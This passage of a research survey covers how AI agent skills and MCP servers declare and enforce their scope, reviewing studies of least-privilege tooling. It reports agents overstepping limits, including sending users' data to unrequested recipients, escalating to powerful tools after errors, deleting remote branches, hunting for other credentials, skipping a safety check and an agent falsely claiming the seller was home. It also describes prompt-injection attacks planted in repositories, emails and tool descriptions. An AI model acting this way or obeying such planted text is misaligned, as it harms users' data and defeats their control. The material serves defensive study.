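The score is the average share of checks that the agent's work passed. Fan and colleagues count an agent as having followed a fault into failure if a check related to the fault failed with the original skill but passed with the repaired one. They count it as having recovered if it ran into the fault and its work still passed the related checks. In most of the remaining pairs, the agent either failed with both versions or did not use the faulty part.

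The three models read the skill in 93% to 100% of the runs, so the differences between them came from what they did after reading it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected and corrected faults about twice as often as the other two, which is why repairing the skills helped it least. When an agent acted on a fault, its score fell by 0.366 points on average, and the drop was similar for all three models.

Overpromising, where the documentation describes a feature that the code lacks, caused the most failures. It accounted for 41 of the 97 runs in which an agent failed after following a fault. Agents did much better when the documentation and the code both covered a behavior but contradicted each other, recovering in 13 of 18 such runs. An agent can compare two contradictory pieces of evidence, but a missing feature may leave it with nothing to compare.

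Even faulty skills raised scores by about 0.2 compared with no skill, more than repairing them added for any of the models. A user who refused every skill with a known mismatch would therefore have lost more than they gained on these tasks. Repaired skills scored lower than faulty ones on 6 of the 49 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 9 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14 with Qwen3.6-35B.

The failure rates of 12% to 30% do not apply to everyday use. Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the faults and made the skill difficult to work around, so an ordinary request would run into a fault less often. All three models were also inexpensive, and stronger models may recover more often. Still, the experiment gives good evidence for the paper's main claim, that the number of inconsistencies in a skill is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail with it.

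### Undisclosed behavior

That claim concerns reliability and does not extend to a skill's undocumented capabilities, which are the mismatches that matter most for security. Fan and colleagues considered these "typically benign", so they set their audit tool to suppress them by default. Only 2 of the 1,182 inconsistencies are of this kind.

They cite He and colleagues for this judgment, but the study's results support only part of it. The harmless cases in that study were those in which the code was more specific than the description. A separate category contained the 428 skills (9.4%) with undeclared security-relevant behavior. The study's checker detected 413 of them. In 212 of the 413, the code used a credential, such as the key to an online account, and sent it to an outside service, although the description did not cover this. In another 91, text from the user or from local files could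 reach a system command, which an attacker could exploit.

Many of these cases may be innocent. A script that uses a paid service has to send that service a key, and the script's developer may have thought this too obvious to mention. He et al. did not try to establish intent or whether anyone was harmed.

Fan and colleagues' experiment would probably have missed such harm even if it had included undocumented capabilities, because its programs checked the finished work. If a skill draws a chart correctly and also uploads the user's data, the chart still passes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ability to recover from failures, which protected it from false claims, would not help either, because nothing has failed from the agent's perspective.

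Undisclosed behavior can also occur without an attacker or excessive permissions. *SkillPrivus* (2026) studies privacy harms from what it calls "honest-but-negligent" skills. It defines these as skills that contain no malware and use only the access they were granted, but use it for more than the user was told. The receipt skill that sends its developer a usage record is a mild example.

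## When does an agent do more than its task authorizes?

An agent can exceed its task even when it uses an accurately described skill, because the same action can suit one request and go beyond another. Suppose a skill's description lists everything the skill can do, including sending a report to a contact on Telegram, a messaging service. Sending the report is the task if the user asks for that, but if the user only asks to see the report, sending it shares their data with someone they never mentioned. A check for mismatches between the skill's description and its code would pass the skill in both cases.

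### How SkillScope judges an action

Wu and colleagues built SkillScope to compare each action with the user's request. For an action *a* and a request *p*, the rule is:

excess(a, p) = sensitive(a) and [not authorized(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)]

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data elsewhere, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is authorized if the request covers the operation, the data it uses, the destination and any side effects. Permissions in the agent's settings do not count as authorization. An action is unnecessary if the agent could leave it out and still produce the steps and side effects the user asked for and a result that meets the user's goal.

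An agent overreaches only when it takes an unauthorized action. If a user tells an agent to look anywhere in the receipts folder for June's receipts, the agent is authorized to open November's, though it may not need to.

Wu and colleagues' example is a real skill called deep-work. Its declared purpose is to record periods of concentrated work on the user's own computer and draw a heat map of them. But the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to a Telegram recipient, and to collect the computer's identifiers, network settings and traces of past commands so they can be sent elsewhere. The table applies the rule to two requests.

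| Action | "Show my graph for the last seven days" | "Generate the report and send it to Alex on Telegram" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the work records and draw the report | needed | needed |
| Send the report to Alex on Telegram | excess | needed |
| Collect and send details of the computer | excess | excess |

SkillScope looks for such actions in five steps:

1. It builds a graph of the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts. Links show their order, the data that passes between them and which instruction runs which script.
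2. A language model compares each action with the skill's declared purpose. It keeps the doubtful ones, including those that would be proper for some requests and not for others.
3. For each path through the graph that reaches a doubtful action, a model writes a request that should trigger it. It also creates any files the task needs, such as a small code repository.
4. The system runs the task in an isolated environment, then runs it again with the doubtful action removed. It deletes the instruction or makes the relevant part of the script return immediately.
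5. A model judges whether the request authorized the action, and whether the second run still did what the user asked.

When the user asks only to see the deep-work graph, the agent can show it without the Telegram step, so the step is unnecessary. The request also did not authorize that step.

The necessity test can give odd results. If a skill saves a backup before editing a file, the backup counts as excess because the edit would be the same without it, although many users would want it. The test also removes only one action at a time. If a skill sends the same query to two services and needs only one answer, removing either query leaves the task complete, so both count as unnecessary.

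The verdicts also depend on which model judges the cases. On 737 human-labeled cases, GPT-5.1 agreed with the labels 91% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 80%.

### How common excess actions are

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 200 skills, half of which had excess actions according to human annotators. It caught 95 of those 100 (a recall of 95%) and wrongly flagged 6 of the others, so 94.06% of the skills it flagged had excess actions (its precision). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.53%. It fell to 79.22% when a model judged which actions were necessary from the files alone, without running the task.

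The researchers then ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, and it flagged 6,590 of them, or 9.6%.

The test's precision does not apply directly to marketplace skills, because far fewer than half of them are likely to have excess actions. If 100 out of 1,000 skills had excess actions, then at the test's error rates SkillScope would correctly flag 95 of them and wrongly flag 54 (6%) of the other 900. Only 95 of its 149 flags, or 64%, would be correct.

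Those error rates would also flag 14.9% of all skills, more than SkillScope did. If π is the true share of skills with excess actions, a flagging rate of 9.65% implies:

0.95π + 0.06(1 − π) = 0.0965, so π ≈ 0.041

Precision would then be 0.95 × 0.041 / 0.0965, or about 40%, and most of the 6,590 flags would be false.

An audit of the flagged skills gave a much better result, with reviewers confirming 282 of the 300 flags they sampled. After weighting for the mix of skills, Wu and colleagues estimated that 94.16% of flags were valid. If that is right, SkillScope's false alarm rate in the marketplaces must be about 0.6%, a tenth of its rate in the test.

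This is plausible because the marketplace skills offered fewer opportunities for error. SkillScope extracted an average of 1.1 actions from each, while the test skills contained about 10.6 each. However, the reviewers saw SkillScope's explanation of each case, which may have inclined them to agree. True precision is therefore probably somewhat below 94%, but well above 40%.

The 9.6% is a share of skills, not uses, and it includes any skill that exceeds at least one of the requests written for it. SkillScope wrote those requests to reach doubtful actions, so a user who never makes such a request may never see the excess.

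Of the flagged skills, 5,541 involved written instructions and only 1,498 involved scripts, with some overlap, so a scan of the code alone would miss most of them.

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the source code of 2,562 MCP servers for sensitive operations. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56%), system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), file operations in 613 (24%) and direct use of memory in 25 (1%). This and other earlier measurements of MCP servers did not consider the user's task.

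The paper calls these "threats", but a tool may need them to do its job, as a weather tool needs the network. The counts estimate what the code could do. They can't show whether that is more than a task requires, because no task is specified. They are more useful for estimating how much damage an excess action could do. Li and colleagues point out that MCP servers often run directly on the user's computer, without the isolation and permission checks that phones impose on apps.

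### Removing the excess without breaking the skill

SkillScope adds a condition to an excess action rather than deleting it from the skill, because deletion would also block the action when a user asks for it. In deep-work, the agent may send the report to Telegram only if the user explicitly asks it to send or synchronize the report there. SkillScope writes this condition into the skill's instructions and, where necessary, splits a script so that the agent can run one part without the other.

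The researchers counted 472 excess actions during tasks in the 95 skills that SkillScope had correctly flagged. The conditions cut this number by 88.56%, to 54. The agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 when the researchers deleted the actions instead. The conditions also stopped 86% to 90% of the excess actions in four commercial agents, including Claude Code and Cursor.

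The 88.56% reduction excludes the instances that SkillScope failed to detect. The annotators had found 507 instances, of which SkillScope missed 35. Counting those, 89 would remain and the reduction would be 82%. The test also seems to have reused the tasks from which SkillScope derived its conditions, so results might be worse on new kinds of requests.

Some of the remaining failures happened because the agent overlooked a condition among the skill's other instructions. These conditions are text that a model has to interpret and follow.

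### Where excess comes from

A package's author, the agent itself and hostile input can each cause an agent to exceed its task. An author may do this deliberately, to steal data, or carelessly, by telling the agent to gather "sufficient context" for every request. SkillScope covers both cases but does not try to distinguish them. It identifies suspect actions from the skill's own files, so its findings on the 6,590 skills provide little evidence about the other two causes.

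Hostile input includes instructions planted in text the agent reads. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The user's access token permitted every step. The attack would have failed if the token had allowed the agent to read only the repository the task concerned.

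An agent can also exceed its task when the package is honest and nobody is attacking. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives an agent six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are ordinary, and the other three have broader access, change more or bypass safeguards.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools do this through the personnel system, which validates and logs the change. One powerful tool skips the validation by writing directly to the database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

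The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent calls a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They also counted agents that tried every ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, which was still avoidable because every ordinary tool works on the second call. The table gives percentages of scenarios for the seven models in both studies.

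| Model | Powerful tool too early (Yang and colleagues) | Powerful tool too early (rerun) | Powerful tool at any point (rerun) | Completed without one (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
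| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 |

The original measure makes some models look more restrained than they are. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in only 18% of scenarios, but it eventually used one in 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only a fifth of the tasks.

The two studies' results for Llama-3.1-8B differ widely. In the rerun, after its first error, the model often called tools that did not exist, which ended the run before it could escalate. How researchers run a model can evidently change its result a great deal.

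Most of the premature use of powerful tools was a reaction to errors, at least in the two small Qwen3 models that Parkinson and colleagues also tested without errors. When everything worked, the two models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. With errors, they used one too early in 56.6% and 63.4%. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.2, which chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after two in 35.

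Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from choosing tools with more privileges than a task needs. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The tasks used to measure over-privileged choices are harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse them and has to learn to prefer the tool with fewer privileges.

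Parkinson and colleagues added a short note to every tool description to tell the agents how powerful the tool was, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In some runs, they also instructed the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry tools of the same level first.

In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without any help tried one ordinary tool and then used a powerful one. With the notes, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful one. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Across all scenarios, the model completed 18.8% without a powerful tool when it had no help, 21.5% with the notes, 39.5% with the instruction and 51.1% with both.

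These rates do not show how often agents do this in ordinary use, because real tools do not all fail on the first call and a well-run company would not put master credentials beside the ordinary personnel tool. All the models also predate the current generation. The finding that errors lead agents to use more powerful tools is the most likely to carry over, because it also fits cases from real use.

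### Documented cases

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the company's internal log of agents' misbehavior to explain which actions a reviewing model should block. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the deletion was irreversible.

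In one case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though the job could have belonged to someone else.

Two further examples began with an error, as in ToolPrivBench. An agent whose login failed searched the computer's settings and configuration files for other credentials. When another agent's software release failed a safety check, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In all four examples the agent was pursuing the user's goal, which makes the overreach look like ordinary problem-solving.

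Anthropic distinguishes this overeagerness from honest mistakes, such as believing that a shared resource exists only for testing. It also lists a model having its own goals as a possible cause, but wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The examples show that such overreach happens, but not how often, because Anthropic does not report how many tasks they came from.

People can disagree about what the user authorized. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in the Associated Press story *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there and knew nothing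 about the sale.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's report, Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but told the newspaper that he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that he had a standing setting that let Muse answer messages, but expected it to ask again before anyone visited. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), written while Meta was still investigating, said it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority it already had.

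Muse reportedly wrote that it had never asked for consent, but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what the settings allowed.

If the setting covered the whole exchange, Muse stayed within its granted authority but may still have overreached. Sellers enter a pickup address so that a buyer can eventually use it, so giving it to someone who has agreed to a price is not obviously outside the task. Robb objects that he expected to approve the visit first, and he may have understood the setting differently from how Meta's software applied it. The message that he was at home is easier to judge, because it was false and selling a keyboard did not require it.

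## In what form should an agent's scope be declared?

Muse had a setting that let it answer messages, and whether it overstepped in the keyboard sale depends on what that setting covered. A more precise setting might have left no doubt, but precise declarations are harder to write because the writer has to foresee what the agent will need.

### One scope in six forms

The table below shows the receipt skill's scope in six forms, for a user who wants June's total. One form is an OAuth scope. OAuth is a standard that lets an online service give another program a token for part of a user's account, so the program never needs the password. The scope is the part of the account that the token covers. The OAuth row assumes the receipts are in an online storage account.

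| Form | The receipt skill's scope | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prose description | "Reads your receipts and writes a report" | No program can enforce it |
| Coarse permission list | Read files, write files, use the network | Covers the whole home folder and every address |
| OAuth scope | Read and create files in the storage account | Covers every document in the account |
| Manifest with named folders and addresses | Read the receipts folder, write to the reports folder, connect to the developer's server | Covers the other eleven months, and lets any data go to the developer |
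| Rule over tool arguments | Allow the reading tool only for paths inside receipts/June, and the writing tool only for reports/June | Blocks the search for the missing hotel bill, and is useless in July |
| Policy generated for one task | A similar rule, which a model writes when the user makes the request | Contains any mistake the model makes |

A publisher can write a description, a permission list or a manifest without knowing what any user will ask for, but a rule that depends on the request, such as one limited to June, can't be written until the user makes it.

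The forms also differ in what they can limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a system can apply least privilege: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent passes, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent receives. A list of permitted tools covers only the first of these. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three common agent-building kits and found that, by default, all three control which tools an agent has. The paper warns that this is not the same as authorizing each call. Without a check on each call, an agent with a payment tool could pay any amount to anyone.

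### What MCP and Agent Skills let a publisher declare

The current MCP specification dates from July 28, 2026, and *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) still described it as the latest in September. It mainly changes how servers handle connections, according to its announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Besides a tool's name, description and arguments, the publisher can declare the form of its output and add annotations about its behavior.

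A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March explains the four behavioral annotations, each of which is a yes-or-no hint:

- **readOnlyHint:** the tool changes nothing. The default is no.
- **destructiveHint:** its changes may destroy something, as opposed to adding to it. The default is yes.
- **idempotentHint:** repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. The default is no.
- **openWorldHint:** the tool deals with outside parties. The default is yes.

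By default, a tool without annotations is treated as the worst case, but many servers omit the annotations, and the programs that connect to them vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. The hints are also coarse, because none of them specifies a folder, an address or a purpose. A receipt tool that writes a report and sends a usage record could have the same hints as a tool that writes a report and uploads the whole home folder, since both change something, destroy nothing and contact an outside party.

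Clients (the programs on the agent's side) may rely on annotations only from trusted servers, so annotations suit a company that runs its own servers. Such a company can reasonably skip confirmation for a tool annotated as read-only, but a stranger's server can put the same annotation on a tool that deletes files. The blog post advises using annotations to decide when to ask the user, and using network controls or isolation for anything that needs a guarantee. It notes that, in practice, most clients treat the user's decision to install a server as enough reason to trust it.

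The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had a feature closer to a list of named folders, which the client used to tell a server where to work, but MCP's draft documentation now marks it as deprecated. For servers that use OAuth, the July specification lets the list of tools depend on the scopes the user has granted. This limits the agent, but it relies on scopes the service has defined.

The Agent Skills format provides only a description and an allowed-tools field for declaring scope, and in Claude Code that field does not limit the agent. A publisher could also write "open only the month the user asked about" into the skill's instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out that this kind of security guidance depends on the model to follow it, so text the agent reads later can override it.

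### AgentBound: a manifest that the user completes

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) designed an Android-style manifest for MCP servers. To decide what the manifest should be able to express, they collected 16 uses of agents from 11 papers and matched them with Android permissions. They then dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, merged similar ones and added a few for desktop computers. The resulting vocabulary has 18 capabilities, such as reading files, running system commands, connecting to the network and recording sound.

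The system works in three steps:

1. The publisher lists the generic capabilities the server needs and describes its purpose in a sentence or two.
2. When the agent is about to start the server, the user turns each capability into a concrete permission. "Read files" becomes read-only access to one folder, and "connect to the network" becomes one web address. The publisher can fill in details that never change, such as the address of the only service the server contacts.
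3. AgentBound starts the server in a container, an isolated environment that holds only those folders, addresses and settings. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest does not list, AgentBound stops the run.

If the receipt skill were an MCP server, its manifest would list reading, writing and network access. The user could then choose June's folder, and the script could not open the other eleven. The script would also need permission to contact the developer's server to send its usage record, so the user would learn about that connection. But once the user approved the address, the script could send the receipts there too.

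Most of the protection comes from the user's choices in the second step. Among 296 popular servers, 83% needed network access, 80% needed to read environment variables (settings that often hold account keys), and 74% needed to read files. A generic list of permissions therefore does little to distinguish a suspicious server from an ordinary one, and Android's install warnings had the same problem.

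Few developers will write manifests for servers that already exist, so the researchers had language models generate them. One model reads a server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest five times, giving a reason for each capability. A stronger model then merges the drafts and checks them against the code. Each manifest cost about 17 cents to generate.

The paper reports that 80.9% of the generated manifests were correct. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Of these developers, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, 4 were still discussing it, and the rest did not reply. The 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21, with a margin of error from about 60% to 92%. One developer objected that the server called online services and never read local files. Another wanted access limited to the environment variables the server used, a restriction that AgentBound leaves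 to the second step.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. Much of that agreement is easy to get, because a typical server needs only about three capabilities, so even an empty manifest would match on about four-fifths of the decisions. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest left out. If the 48 servers needed about 150 capabilities in total, the generator missed roughly 15% of them. The paper reports 4%, but that would be correct only if each server needed about twelve. A missing capability is safe but inconvenient, since AgentBound would block something the server has to do.

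In a test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped the attacks involving eight servers and some of those involving a ninth. When a map server's code secretly replaced Google's address with another, AgentBound blocked the connection because the manifest allowed connections only to Google's. It could not stop a clock server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different account, because the transfer used another server's legitimate access and broke no rule. A tester approved the permissions in these runs, so the results do not show how well ordinary users would choose.

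The container delayed a server's start by roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds and added less than a millisecond to each later operation. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of OAuth permissions

AgentBound needs a new manifest for each server, whereas services such as Gmail and Slack already publish OAuth scopes and the operations each one permits. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these lists to calculate which scopes an agent should request.

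The agent first submits a plan listing the operations it intends to call. Often several scopes permit the same operation, as is the case for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a poor result. Suppose scope A permits three operations, including the first one in the plan, scope B permits four, including the second, and scope C permits five, including both. Picking separately selects A and B, whose operation counts add up to seven, although C alone would cover both planned operations with a count of five.

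MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once. Let x(s) be 1 if it selects scope s and 0 if it does not, and let cost(s) be the number of operations that s permits. MiniScope solves:

minimize Σ cost(s) · x(s), such that for each planned operation, x(s) = 1 for at least one scope s that permits it

Scopes that the user has already granted stay selected, so the solution adds only what is missing. MiniScope asks the user whether to allow the new scopes once, for the session, always, or not at all. It then checks every call the agent makes, and keeps the user's real credentials out of the agent's reach.

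The researchers applied the same calculation to the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that permitted 50 operations, including changing and deleting email, although the read-only functions it displayed needed only 32. The difference is G − N with all the connector's functions as the task, so the surplus for any single request would be larger.

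MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Language models generated the requests, so real users might have to confirm more or fewer.

MiniScope calculates the least authority that the agent's plan needs, which may be more than the user's request needs. In the paper's example, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the smallest set of scopes will include permission to delete. MiniScope then relies on the user to notice that a reply should not need that permission.

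A task may also have no single smallest set of sufficient permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. About 3% of the Google tasks and 30–33% of the tasks in Microsoft Graph, which covers the company's email, files and user accounts, could be done with two or more sets of permissions that each allowed something the others did not.

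For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's database service, with either of two scopes. One permits 286 operations in 10 services and can change data. The other is read-only but permits 565 operations in 27 services. By default, MiniScope would choose the scope that can change data, because it permits fewer operations. A user who feared damage more than disclosure would prefer the read-only scope. Xu proposes showing such alternatives to whoever approves the request. This would make the tradeoff clear, but it would also give a hurried user more to read.

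### Resource trees and credentials for one task

An OAuth scope usually covers a kind of operation across a whole account. An agent that needs to add one event to a calendar may therefore have to receive the entire calendar. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, address this by having each application arrange its contents in a tree. A calendar's tree might divide into years, months and days, and a file system's into folders and files. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action. For the receipts it could be:

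Directory(receipts)::Directory(June), read

In AC4A's permissions, a question mark stands for any value, so Year(?)::Month(January) covers every January. AC4A works out what access an agent's action needs, subtracts each permission the user has granted for that kind of action, and allows the action only if nothing remains. If the agent needs to read the folders for May and June but has permission only for June, May remains and AC4A refuses the action. The same method covers agents that work through a web browser, where AC4A can restrict access to parts of a page.

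The application's developer must supply the tree, the subtraction function and the link between each operation and the resources it touches. AC4A relies on all three being correct. If the subtraction function wrongly returned an empty remainder, the agent would get access that nobody had granted. The tree also limits how precise a permission can be. Because the receipts are in monthly folders, a permission can easily cover just June, but no branch would correspond to "all receipts except the pharmacy's". Information can also cross branches. Sharma and Grossman note that an agent with access to this week's calendar could learn about next week's events from an entry marked as weekly.

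An agent can also carry its declared scope with it, so that the services it contacts can check its limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth with a signed credential that identifies the user, the agent and what the user has delegated. An agent booking a holiday would then be authorized to buy from particular booking services up to a spending limit, instead of having the user's card number in its prompt. A user could also issue separate credentials for work and private life. A service could then refuse an agent that tried to fill in a personal form with information from a work document, which would enforce one simple norm of contextual integrity.

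*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes would not be enough. A scope names an operation, such as paying, but the user's task also specifies the payee and the amount, and the amount may come from an invoice held by another service. The paper's system, PAuth, derives a specific authorization from the wording of the request. In the paper's own tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. *Authorization Architectures* is more cautious about this approach, because a request can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt can contain a request for more than the user intended.

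### Conseca: a policy for each purpose

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a language model write a new policy for every request. Their system, Conseca, gives this model the user's request, the documentation of the available tools and some trusted context, such as folder names and colleagues' email addresses. The model is not given the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted there by an attacker cannot change the policy. An ordinary program then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy.

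For each operation, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deleting email. It permits sending if Alice is the sender, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work addresses.

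The rule does not match the reason. It would accept anyone at work.com, even people who are not on the list, and an address at work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different organization. It would also block a reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down". Conseca relies on experts to catch such discrepancies, and can ask the user to approve the policy. The user would then be comparing a description with code, as people who check skills do.

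Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The agent completed an average of 14 tasks without any policy, 12 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that prohibited all changes. They also planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only wanted the emails sorted. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed about as many tasks with Conseca as with the fixed ban on deletion, and Conseca prevented a mistake that the ban did not, though 20 tasks are too few for an exact comparison.

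The policy's author also can't foresee some needs without seeing the emails. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", nobody can write a narrow policy without reading the email. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) makes a similar choice for coding agents. Its system predicts what a task will need and sets an upper limit on the agent's authority before the agent reads any project text or tool output. Helper agents can receive only part of that authority.

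### Effort, precision and predictability

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. They classified each one by how it specifies the policy, how it derives the policy from what the user provides, and how it enforces the result:

- **Specification** ranges from ordinary language and fixed options, such as "always" or "once", through labels that mark data as private or public, to structured rules and complete programs.
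- **Derivation** ranges from a model that predicts the policy without being told, through a model that translates the user's instructions, to software that applies the user's own rules exactly.
- **Enforcement** may depend on the agent's cooperation, a second model, code that a model has written, an ordinary program or the user's answer to a prompt.

Twelve proposals require little effort from the user, eleven have a formal specification, and twelve enforce the policy deterministically, meaning that the same action under the same policy always gets the same answer. No proposal has all three properties. Of the twelve that require little effort, five also have deterministic enforcement and two others have a formal specification. MiniScope has a formal specification and deterministic enforcement but requires the user to answer prompts. AC4A comes close to having all three, but Michael and Roesner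 find no formal definition behind its resource types, and the functions it takes from applications might use a model.

Michael and Roesner believe a system could combine all three, since most pairs already occur together. Such a system would still have to turn a few words from the user into exact rules. If a model does this, deterministic enforcement guarantees that the agent obeys the model's interpretation, which may not be what the user meant. Progent, one of the systems in the survey, lets users write structured rules for a tool's arguments, but they then have to learn how to write them.

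Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. This is a serious omission because an agent's needs often change partway through a task.

### How narrow a declaration should be

A broad declaration hides excessive behavior. If the receipt skill declares that it uses the network, its usage record and its backup upload are both within the declared scope. Checks for undeclared behavior would also give publishers a reason to declare broadly, since they can never catch a publisher who declares everything. Such checks therefore need a counterpart to Stowaway that looks for declared access the code never uses.

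Narrow declarations break tasks. A rule that covers only June's folder stops the agent from finding the hotel bill in the user's inbox. The user then has to extend the permission or accept an incomplete total, and a user who faces this choice often is likely to choose "always allow". A narrow rule on one tool may also do harm if a broader tool remains available, since errors led agents to use more powerful tools in the simulations by Yang and colleagues.

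Generating a policy for each task avoids both problems if the model judges the task correctly, but a misjudgment is hard to spot because the resulting policy looks as precise as a correct one.

It makes sense for the publisher and the user's request to each define part of the scope. The publisher knows which servers the code contacts and what kinds of data it handles, and can declare these as a fixed upper limit. The user's request specifies the folder, recipient and amount, so a rule generated from it can narrow that limit. A mistake in the rule could still let the agent read receipts it doesn't need, but not upload them to an address the publisher didn't declare. AgentBound already has this structure, though the user, rather than a generated rule, narrows the limit. It is unknown how often these limits would interfere with ordinary work, because the tests of AgentBound, MiniScope and Conseca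 did not use real people's requests.

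## How can a declared scope be enforced while the agent runs?

A limit on an agent works only if something stops the agent when it reaches the limit. The model is poorly suited to enforcing the limit because text it reads can change what it attempts. The conditions that SkillScope adds to a skill's instructions have this weakness. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares building a model that is always harmless to writing software that is always harmless. It argues from decades of security practice that such efforts are not enough and that the whole system needs protection.

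Operating systems use a reference monitor, a check between a program and everything the program can affect. It must cover every action and be impossible for the program to alter, and it should be simple enough for people to verify. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, the tools to the system calls through which programs request services, and the runtime to the kernel, the core of the operating system that grants or refuses those requests. In all four agents they tested, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, whereas an operating system would keep the two separate.

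### One tool call, four checkpoints

Suppose an agent has totaled June's receipts and now tries to upload the report to an expenses service run by the user's employer. Four kinds of checkpoint could stop the upload.

| Checkpoint | Information it has | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool proxy, between the model and its tools | The tool's name and arguments, including the text of the report | What a script does once it starts |
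| Operating-system sandbox, around the running tool | The files and connections the tool really opens | The user's request |
| Network filter | The destination | Usually the contents, because of encryption |
| Limited credential, checked by the expenses service | The account and the operation requested | What the agent does anywhere else |

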